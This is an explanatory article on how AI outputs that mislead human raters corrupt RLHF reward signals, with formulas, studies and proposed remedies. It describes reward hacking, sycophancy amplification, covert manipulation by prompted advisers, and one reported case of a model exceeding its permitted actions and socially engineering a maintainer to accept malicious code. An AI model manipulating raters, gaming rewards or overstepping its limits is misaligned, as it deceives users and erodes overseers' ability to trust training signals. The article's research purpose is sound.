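# How AI manipulation that human raters cannot detect corrupts reward signals, and the proposed remedies

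## How human ratings become a training signal

Developers train many AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, on human ratings. A rater may be a contractor paid to compare outputs or a user who clicks a thumbs-up, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. But a rating reflects only what the rater believed about an output, so when an output earns a good rating by misleading a rater who does not notice, training strengthens the misleading behaviour.

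In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Instead of programming a definition of grasping, they showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which clip came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the single camera view, from which evaluators could not tell a grasp from a hand that blocked the line of sight.

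Training rewarded the agent when evaluators believed the hand held the object. An agent in this set-up starts with random movements, and any movement that happens to look like grasping wins its comparison and becomes more frequent. Hovering in front of the lens was easier to learn than closing on an object because it takes less motor skill. The agent could learn this without any intent to deceive, or even any representation of the person watching. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. The fix changed what evaluators could see, and it required someone to first notice the trick and work out which information was missing.

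### From comparisons to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure behind these experiments. The model acts according to a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. Software then selects pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks one clip as better, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. For a language model, the pair is two answers to the same prompt.

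The comparisons then have to become numbers. A second neural network, the reward model, gives each clip or answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices.

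Suppose evaluators prefer a hovering hand to an obvious miss nine times in ten, and split evenly between hovering and a real grasp. The best-fitting reward model then scores hovering ln 9, or about 2.2 points, above the miss and gives it the same score as the real grasp. The model predicts the evaluators' choices exactly, so the equal scores are not a modeling error.

In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted score. People see very little of the policy's behavior during this step. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. To teach a simulated robot a backflip, OpenAI used about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gained about 70 hours of simulated experience.

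For language models, the standard objective includes a penalty. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give it in this form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref a reference model, usually the model before this stage. E is the average over prompts and answers. The KL term measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. The penalty discourages bizarre outputs that happen to score well, but it penalizes misleading and useful changes alike. It is also weak against a misleading habit that the reference model already shows occasionally, because making that habit more frequent is a small drift.

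Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the same comparisons, including those the raters got wrong.

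### Three rewards and the gaps between them

The word "reward" can refer to three quantities in this process, and the robot hand pulls them apart.

| Quantity | Meaning | For the hovering hand |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, R* | The value an output really has for the people it should serve | Low: the hand holds nothing |
| Human reward, R_human | The rating a real person gives with limited time and information | High: the clip looks like a grasp |
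| Training reward, R_train | The score that training optimises, usually a reward model's imitation of human ratings | High: the reward model predicts approval |

R_human and R_train differ because the reward model learns from few comparisons and must extrapolate. The policy may then produce outputs that score well but that no person would approve of. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training keeps the policy from exploiting these weaknesses. People see the odd new behaviour and rate it poorly.

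Collecting more comparisons does not close a gap between R* and R_human. If evaluators mistake hovering for grasping, they will also approve the next hundred clips of hovering. Hiring more evaluators does not help if they all see the same camera view. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but errors from an illusion that misleads everyone in the same direction do not.

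R* and R_train can also diverge when no human rater is involved. Researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners using the game's own score as the reward. The agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. A spectator would have spotted this at once, and Dharna and colleagues present human judgment as the natural response to such failures. The robot hand example comes from an experiment that used human judgment.

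Where ratings do feed the training, the total gap is a sum:

R* − R_train = (R* − R_human) + (R_human − R_train)

Wang and colleagues call the total the proxy gap. The two parts may cancel on a given output, but optimisation searches for outputs with a high R_train, and some of those score highly only because of the gap. Reward hacking is the general name for gaining a high training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

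Reward corruption, a related term, is a systematic gap between the reward given and the true reward. In the robot-hand case, the AI's own behaviour produced the gap. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalised the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* using a corruption function, which maps the true reward in each situation to the reward the agent observes. Their examples include software bugs, broken sensors and a supervisor who "may be deceived". They call the problem harder than ordinary noise because the observed reward may be biased.

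Everitt and colleagues also proved that an agent cannot learn to overcome corrupted rewards without further assumptions. For a world in which hovering is worthless and its high ratings are corrupt, there is a mirror world in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption is reversed to match, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. No policy can do well in both worlds. Any policy's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward is at least half that of the worst policy. Something other than the ratings has to distinguish the two worlds. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers can guarantee that some situations are free of corruption; in the robot experiment, the white lines served this purpose.

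This worry predates RLHF on neural networks. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) credits Marcus Hutter with discussing in 2005 how an advanced AI might increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who give them. Hibbard also concedes that his own 2001 proposal, to reward an AI for visible signs of human happiness, could be corrupted in the same way.

This kind of corruption leads to outer misalignment, in which the training objective differs from what the designers want, so even a model that optimises it perfectly goes wrong. In inner misalignment, the objective is sound, but the model learns a different goal that happened to earn reward during training. The robot hand is an example of outer misalignment, and a more capable policy trained on the same ratings might just have produced a more convincing fake.

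### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation means covertly changing a person's judgment through false beliefs, omissions or biases instead of relevant reasons. It can be unintentional.

Open persuasion also changes judgments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as offering facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeed only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. A model deserves its rating if it persuades the rater with a derivation the rater can follow and check.

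An honest error can also receive too high a rating, but without manipulating the rater. A model may give a wrong date because its training data contained the wrong date, and a tired rater may let it pass. Honest error can easily become manipulation, though. If raters miss wrong answers more often when the tone is assured than when it is hesitant, training will favour the assured tone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) relays the suggestion that language models came to sound authoritative, even when wrong, in roughly this way.

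Deliberate deception is a special case of manipulation in which the deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Manipulation can also use only true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping a person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Akbulut and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Carroll and colleagues focus on manipulation that designers did not intend. They suggest that a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they find no agreed way to measure this. They also see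 a drawback in leaving intent out, because a system that misled someone once, by accident, while trying random actions would then count as a manipulator.

That drawback matters little when training on ratings, because a single accident does little harm and the behaviour that matters is the kind that recurs because it was rewarded. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training, whether or not the system planned it. The hovering hand fits this definition. Researchers have since proved that raters who see only part of what happens can reward deception, and have observed misleading behaviour in language models trained on the judgments of paid raters and on user satisfaction.

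Whether manipulation has to be covert is also disputed. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to tying the two too closely, since a person can recognize a guilt trip and still give in to it. This is a fair point about manipulation in general, but covert influence is the harder problem with raters, because a rater who notices the influence can at least mark the output down.

### Why checking is hard even for experts

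Raters can judge a backflip at a glance, but much of what current models produce is harder to judge, and specialist knowledge no longer guarantees a correct rating. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts in the relevant areas. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars each.

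The evaluators initially marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every case the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Using the initial marks as a training signal would have penalised correct physics and rewarded any model that reproduced the experts' errors.

These were favourable conditions for checking. Every problem had a definite numerical answer, the experts had worked out the solutions themselves, the evaluators had a reason to check again, and no one was misleading them. The mistakes in the solutions also counted against the model, which gave the evaluators something to investigate. They would have had no such prompt if a wrong answer had matched a wrong solution.

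Chandra and colleagues write that some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, two models applied formulas for five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler mistakes. Once, it took its starting data from a relevant published paper when the question had specified different data, so a rater who looked up the paper would have found the numbers there.

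Developers can avoid some of this by having a program check answers, as they do for mathematics and code. But Wang and colleagues note that checking only the final answer gives the same score to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented justification. The training signal for the justification, and for advice, summaries or research plans that no program can verify, still depends on what a person, or a model that imitates one, can see.

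## Why people fail to notice that an AI is manipulating them

When an AI gives someone a misleading answer, they may notice that it is misleading, change their beliefs or choices because of it, or rate it highly. Each of these can happen without the others. Training on ratings depends directly only on the rating, so a person who rates a misleading answer highly rewards it even if they never act on it. Noticing the manipulation protects the training signal only if the person also marks the answer down.

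### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues measured all three outcomes in a randomised trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). PNAS published a version of the study in September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Each of the 233 participants made three hypothetical decisions. Some chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

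Every decision had one option designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that showed signs of an online scam, one that exceeded the stated budget, and one with a low initial price and recurring fees. For emotional problems, they were avoidance, venting, and self-blame. Participants rated the four options, chatted with an adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

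All the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and received the participant's personality traits. The neutral adviser was instructed to serve the user. The manipulative adviser had one of the harmful options as a secret target. Under its prompt, it would earn 100 points for steering the user to that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. Another version had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

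| Outcome | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
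| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The abstract gives different purchase figures, 62.3% for the hidden aim and 35.8% for the neutral adviser, which would narrow the gap from 33 points to about 27. The figures for ulterior motives are a minimum, because nobody asked participants about such motives and some may have suspected one without saying so.

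The adviser's hidden aim changed many choices but lowered participants' approval only slightly. For emotional problems, participants found the manipulative adviser helpful about as often as the neutral one, although they switched to a harmful option more than three times as often after talking to it. Approval was also a poor measure of how the neutral adviser affected choices. More than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option after a chat with it, yet nearly everyone found it helpful.

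The list of tactics did not increase the share of harmful switches, but participants were more suspicious of the manipulative adviser that had it and approved of it less. Training on these judgments would therefore favour the manipulative adviser without the list, even though it did about the same harm. This evidence is only suggestive, because each percentage for helpfulness or suspicion is based on roughly 40 people, so the gap in approval between the two manipulative advisers is only three or four participants.

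### Noticing and resisting are different

What people say afterwards is a crude measure of whether they noticed manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) let participants flag any chatbot message that looked manipulative to them during the conversation. The 150 participants used the chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation on social media. The chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own interests, in 10 of its 28 turns. The patterns were flattering the user, favouring one brand, claiming human memories or sensations, slipping in a topic the user had not raised, and giving harmful advice.

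Of the 150 participants, 120 (80%) flagged no manipulative turns. Participants flagged sycophancy, in the form of flattery, 4.0% of the time and went along with the suggestion that followed it 77.0% of the time. They flagged claims to human experience most often, at 14.0%, but still complied 73.3% of the time. When participants later rated how present dark patterns had been, their average ratings were near the middle of a seven-point scale. Some may have been vaguely suspicious without connecting the suspicion to a particular message.

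The 77.0% doesn't show how much flattery affected people's choices, because every participant saw the same dark patterns. Without a version that left out the compliment, we can't tell how many people would have accepted the suggestion anyway. A choice between two Paris hotels is better evidence. The chatbot described one hotel warmly, in two or three sentences, and gave the other a single plain sentence. The favoured hotel was more expensive and had lower Google ratings, and participants could check both listings. Half of those without any protection chose it, the same share as chance would produce, though people who had compared the listings should mostly have picked the cheaper, better-rated hotel.

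Four of the five groups had help from AI Watchdog, a separate model that read each turn and appeared on screen as an animated dog. Two groups read a briefing on dark patterns before they started, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two saw a warning whenever AI Watchdog detected a dark pattern, and one of them had to type a reply before continuing.

Warnings that people could dismiss cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, and only 13% of that group chose the worse hotel. When people had to reply, compliance was 63.0%, and with the briefings it was about 60%. None of these three results differed reliably from the result with no help, though a modest effect is easy to miss in groups of 30 people.

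The dismissible warnings made little difference to flagging. Participants flagged 4.3% of the manipulative turns with the warnings and 3.7% without help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. A more mundane explanation is that people have little reason to flag a message when the warning has just done so.

The warnings may also have made people warier of the chatbot in general. The dog gave about four alerts per participant at turns with no scripted manipulation. The compliance rate covers only the manipulative turns, so it cannot show whether people also began rejecting good suggestions. General wariness might protect a shopper, but it does not improve a training signal if it lowers every score equally, because the reward model learns only from differences between scores.

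Other attempts to alert people have done worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). Fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its effect. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Werner and colleagues in which people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product.

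Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a slanted writing assistant. Their opinions moved towards the slant without their noticing, and telling them about the bias before or after did not prevent the shift. The warnings in AI Watchdog worked better, perhaps because they were more specific. They named a suspected tactic and included a question about the message on screen, whereas a shopper who sees a sponsorship label learns of a motive but still has to work out what is wrong with the product.

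### How far the effects vary

In a much larger project at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and rated it again. They then decided whether to act on the belief, for example by committing money.

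The model always had a covert goal. In one condition it was also prompted to use specific manipulative cues, and in another it was prompted not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group read slanted information cards instead of chatting, so the comparison shows what conversation adds to one-sided information.

The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between domains and countries. Akbulut and colleagues warn against assuming that a result from one region holds in another. They also found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. A rater who looks for suspicious phrases could therefore pass an effective manipulation and penalise one that fooled nobody. The measure of success is also limited because it counts every change of mind, including those that came from good arguments.

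The UK government's AI Security Institute has mostly studied influence in this broader sense. Its report *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of work, with dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. One of its main findings is that AI systems can outdo human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts their advantage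 over the experts on policy issues at about 5 points.

However, AI advice does not always influence real decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, another person or nobody. Donations did not differ between the groups, but participants judged the AI advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic. A training process would have recorded only these ratings, not the lack of effect on donations.

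Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not shown up in the real world. That is a serious objection to forecasts about elections, where an AI's message competes with everything else a voter hears. It is less reassuring about ratings, because a rating session resembles a laboratory study. One person reads one answer and judges it straight away, with few competing messages.

### Five causes of missed manipulation

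People miss manipulation for at least five reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

People sometimes fail to notice manipulation because they lack information. Sabour and colleagues' participants could not see the points in the adviser's prompt, just as the people judging the robot hand could not see depth. More skill or time would not have revealed either. The ratings and prices of the Paris hotels, however, were available to anyone who looked.

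Sometimes people have the facts but lack the expertise to interpret them. Hiring experts protects against manipulation less than one might hope. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) asked 225 physicians who worked in neurocritical care to make decisions about cases in that field. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and one to steer them towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

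The share of harmful decisions rose from 2% with the helpful instructions to 49% with the harmful ones, and correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly safer. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians in the whole study reported suspecting systematic steering. Physicians chose correctly most of the time with the helpful instructions, so a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

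Raters also miss manipulation because they lack time. If an answer makes twenty claims, one of them false, a rater who checks three at random has a 15% chance of finding the false one. If the answer makes only five claims, the chance rises to 60%. Long, dense answers are harder to check, and they also persuade better. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI systems' advantage to how quickly they could supply more information. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, coached experts could match it.

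Earlier experiments by the AI Security Institute, with 19 models and over 76,000 participants, tested what makes conversational AI persuasive. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that prompting and further training could also make models more persuasive, but sometimes made them less accurate.

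People also check less when checking takes a lot of effort. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), with 731 participants in total, on whether an AI's explanations reduce overreliance on it. The explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Much of the work that people give an AI does not meet that condition, since they give it to the AI because it is hard.

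People can also have the facts, knowledge and time they need to judge an AI's advice and still judge it badly. Flattery and warm descriptions work by biasing that judgment. Sabour and colleagues suspect that people see AI as objective about numbers and products, which would explain why harmful switches were more common for purchases (49.4% across all advisers) than for emotional problems (32.2%). In AI Watchdog, people who trusted AI more also complied more and reported less awareness of manipulation. The correlations were modest, and participants answered the trust questions after the conversations, so their trust may have resulted from those conversations.

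The last cause is that the AI influences what the rater wants. It changes the rater's standard, and the rater then applies the new standard honestly. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested something close to this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each practitioner analysed data with an AI agent and made four analytical decisions between two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

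Participants followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Because the arguments on both sides were honest, this is at most a borderline case of manipulation. It still creates a problem for ratings, because a rater who got their criteria from the agent will find that the agent's work meets them.

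When an AI changes what a person wants, more information or time does not correct the change, because the person has made no factual mistake. The true reward also becomes unclear, since an output may serve the wishes the person had before the interaction but not their current ones, or the reverse. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-running studies at the AI Security Institute in which people came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Rewarding continued use would train a different kind of companion than rewarding enjoyment would.

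### From study participants to paid raters

Most of these people were acting as users, asking for advice or making a choice. Paid raters have a different job, so the results only partly apply to them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their experiment had to pay for the worse hotel or sleep in it, which may have weakened the motive to check. This is a flaw in a study of consumers, but paid raters work under the same condition because they seldom live with the results of the answers they approve. Participants in this study and in Akbulut and colleagues' study also resembled many contract raters in that they were recruited through crowd-work platforms. The physicians' results suggest that professional credentials alone would not solve the problem.

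Personal manipulation transfers less well to contractors who rate AI answers. Sabour and colleagues' AI advisers had information about each participant's personality and at least ten turns to influence them. A contractor often reads two finished answers to somebody else's question. A compliment to the person who asked does not flatter the contractor, and a model that has no information about the contractor cannot tailor its approach.

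Comparing two answers may also help raters, because one may mention a drawback that the other leaves out. But both answers usually come from the same model, and if both leave out the drawback, raters won't learn about it from the comparison.

Raters also receive instructions and training, which should make them more alert. The closest evidence comes from AI Watchdog, which tested two briefings. Briefed participants flagged about 10% of manipulative turns, compared with 3.7% for participants without help. That difference was not statistically reliable, and even a 10% rate would miss most of the manipulation. But a single briefing is far less training than weeks of practice, and a rater who has read hundreds of answers from one model may learn to recognize its patterns.

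Even when few raters notice manipulation, training rewards it only if the other raters prefer the manipulative answer often enough. Suppose a share q of raters notice the manipulation and always choose an honest answer, while the rest prefer the manipulative answer with probability p. The manipulative answer then wins a share (1 − q) · p of the comparisons, and training favours it only if that share exceeds one half. If 13.2% of raters notice, as with Sabour and colleagues' purchase adviser, p must be above about 58%. If 28.9% notice, p must be above about 70%. If the raters who miss the manipulation find the two answers equally good, even a few raters who notice it are enough to make the honest answer win more often.

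Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study showed no sign of preferring the manipulative advisers. Each participant met only one adviser and so could not compare them, but the neutral adviser received the highest approval for purchases and was level with the best for emotional problems. Training on those judgments would have favoured honesty slightly for purchases and hardly at all for emotional problems.

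However, the prompts for those advisers rewarded them for steering a choice, as did the instructions to the physicians' AI, and any effect on ratings was a by-product. RLHF rewards the rating itself, so it favours whatever kind of manipulation makes raters more satisfied. A model can also manipulate people without being told to. The AI Security Institute describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

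The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right, is therefore what matters for training. Measuring it would require trained raters, working under their usual time limits, to judge a model that had learned from ratings like theirs. Experiments in which someone instructs a model to sell a bad fitness tracker cannot measure it.

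## How a blind spot in ratings becomes behaviour in the model

Some rating errors are accidents, as when a rater clicks the wrong button or loses concentration late in a session. Suppose raters prefer an honest answer to a manipulative one 80% of the time, and accidents then flip 20% of the labels at random. The honest answer keeps 64% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.8) and gains 4% where an accident reverses a vote against it (0.2 × 0.2), so it still wins 68%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead shrinks from ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39 points, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75 points. The honest answer stays ahead at any flip rate below 50%, and more comparisons give a more precise estimate of its lead.

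When raters share a blind spot, they can prefer the worse response on average, and collecting more comparisons then makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Such errors can also arise without manipulation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how shifts in a rater's state can bias their preferences, and how a reward model then learns that bias.

### From a 62% preference to 99% of outputs

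Suppose raters prefer a manipulative answer to an honest one 62 times in 100. The reward model then scores manipulative answers ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49 points, above honest ones. Suppose also that the initial model gives a manipulative answer 1% of the time. The exact solution of the penalised objective, on which DPO also relies, gives the trained policy:

policy(y) ∝ initial(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

A larger β pulls the policy more strongly towards the initial model. Training multiplies the odds of a manipulative answer by exp(0.49/β), so halving β squares the multiplier. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 134, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 1.35 to 1.

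| β | Multiplier on the odds | Manipulative answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 134 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 17,900 | 99% |

Optimisation can make a model manipulative much more often than the 62% of the time that raters preferred the manipulative response. It shifts probability towards the higher-scoring response until the penalty for drifting from the original model outweighs the gain. If that penalty is weak enough, the model gives the manipulative response almost every time.

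The example assumes that all manipulative answers earn the same score. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved more generally that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight exp(r/β) among the initial model's answers. They assumed a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, so the result does not depend on a shortage of data. The size of the change also depends on how often the initial model shows the behaviour, and a behaviour it never shows cannot become more common.

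When manipulative answers vary in score, strong optimisation can reverse the effect of weak optimisation. Suppose nine in ten manipulative answers are clumsy and score 0.3 points below honest ones, while one in ten is convincing and scores 0.5 above. Manipulative answers then score 0.22 points lower than honest ones on average. With weak optimisation (β = 1), training cuts their share from 1% to about 0.8%. With stronger optimisation, most of the manipulative answers that remain are convincing, and the share rises to 13% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05. A developer who tried only weak optimisation would conclude that training discourages manipulation.

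Shapira and colleagues looked for such reward gaps in sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or the user's unfounded challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

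They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N). As N grew, the selected answers became more truthful on most prompts, where correction scored higher, but more sycophantic on a large minority, where agreement scored higher. The experiment does not establish how much of the gap came from the raters, because reward models also make errors.

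Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the reward that stops the amplification, which is to subtract a penalty from every sycophantic answer. In the worked example, the penalty would be 0.49 points, equal to the raters' entire mistaken preference. Applying it requires a detector that can identify sycophantic answers, which is feasible for questions with known answers. Penalizing manipulation that no rater notices would also require a reliable detector, and having one would already solve most of the problem.

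### Why more ratings of the same kind do not help

Without such a detector, training can use only the ratings. Everitt and colleagues studied what an agent can learn in that case. Their model consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, rules for moving between states, a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state, and the corruption function. For the hovering hand, this function turns a true reward near 0 into an observed reward near 1.

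The proof that no agent can overcome arbitrary corruption uses the mirror world described earlier, in which every true reward R* becomes 1 − R*. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds and so acts the same way in both, which means its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. A policy that earns 90 points over 100 steps in one world earns 10 in the other. More ratings would not help, because they would be the same in both worlds.

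This result allows for any corruption, including a world in which every rating is wrong. Real ratings are better than that, so Everitt and colleagues also limited the number of corrupt states, made high true rewards common, and let the agent move freely. They also considered an agent that treats ratings only as evidence about the true reward, rather than as something to maximise. Even this agent can lose 0.99 points per step out of a maximum of 1 when 100 states might be corrupt and only two are. It settles on the state that looks best given the evidence, which doesn't reveal that the state is corrupt.

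Cross-checking helps against inflated ratings, but in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check the rating against. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also assess each state from other states. It needs either one vantage point known to be sound or more than 2q vantage points, of which at most q are corrupt. If at most one is corrupt, three are enough, because at least two will give the true reward.

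For the robot hand, cameras at other angles would count as extra vantage points. Everitt and colleagues designed this condition for faulty sensors and note that human misjudgement probably calls for different assumptions. They suggest combining sources of evidence such as careful human evaluations under safe conditions, people's actions, and stories that convey human values. Decoupled approval, a later proposal, likewise separates the action that people rate from the action that could influence the rating.

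A developer without better information can still optimise less aggressively. A quantiliser picks at random from the options whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its long-run loss is at most about 0.06 points per step.

Everitt and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with four good tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 had about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantiliser's true reward fell to 0.05. The method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones near the top of the reward scale, which is doubtful when many different answers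 can exploit a blind spot.

### Optimising too far

The reward model adds its own errors to those of the raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how these errors grow under optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' scores from the gold model.

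The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and at e (about 2.7) times that distance the entire gain has gone. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score there.

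*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods such as DPO, reporting that the same curve fits them when GPT-4's judgments serve as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also accounted for the amount of data, proving that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand to a million comparisons therefore raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. The same form holds when the labels contain random noise. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

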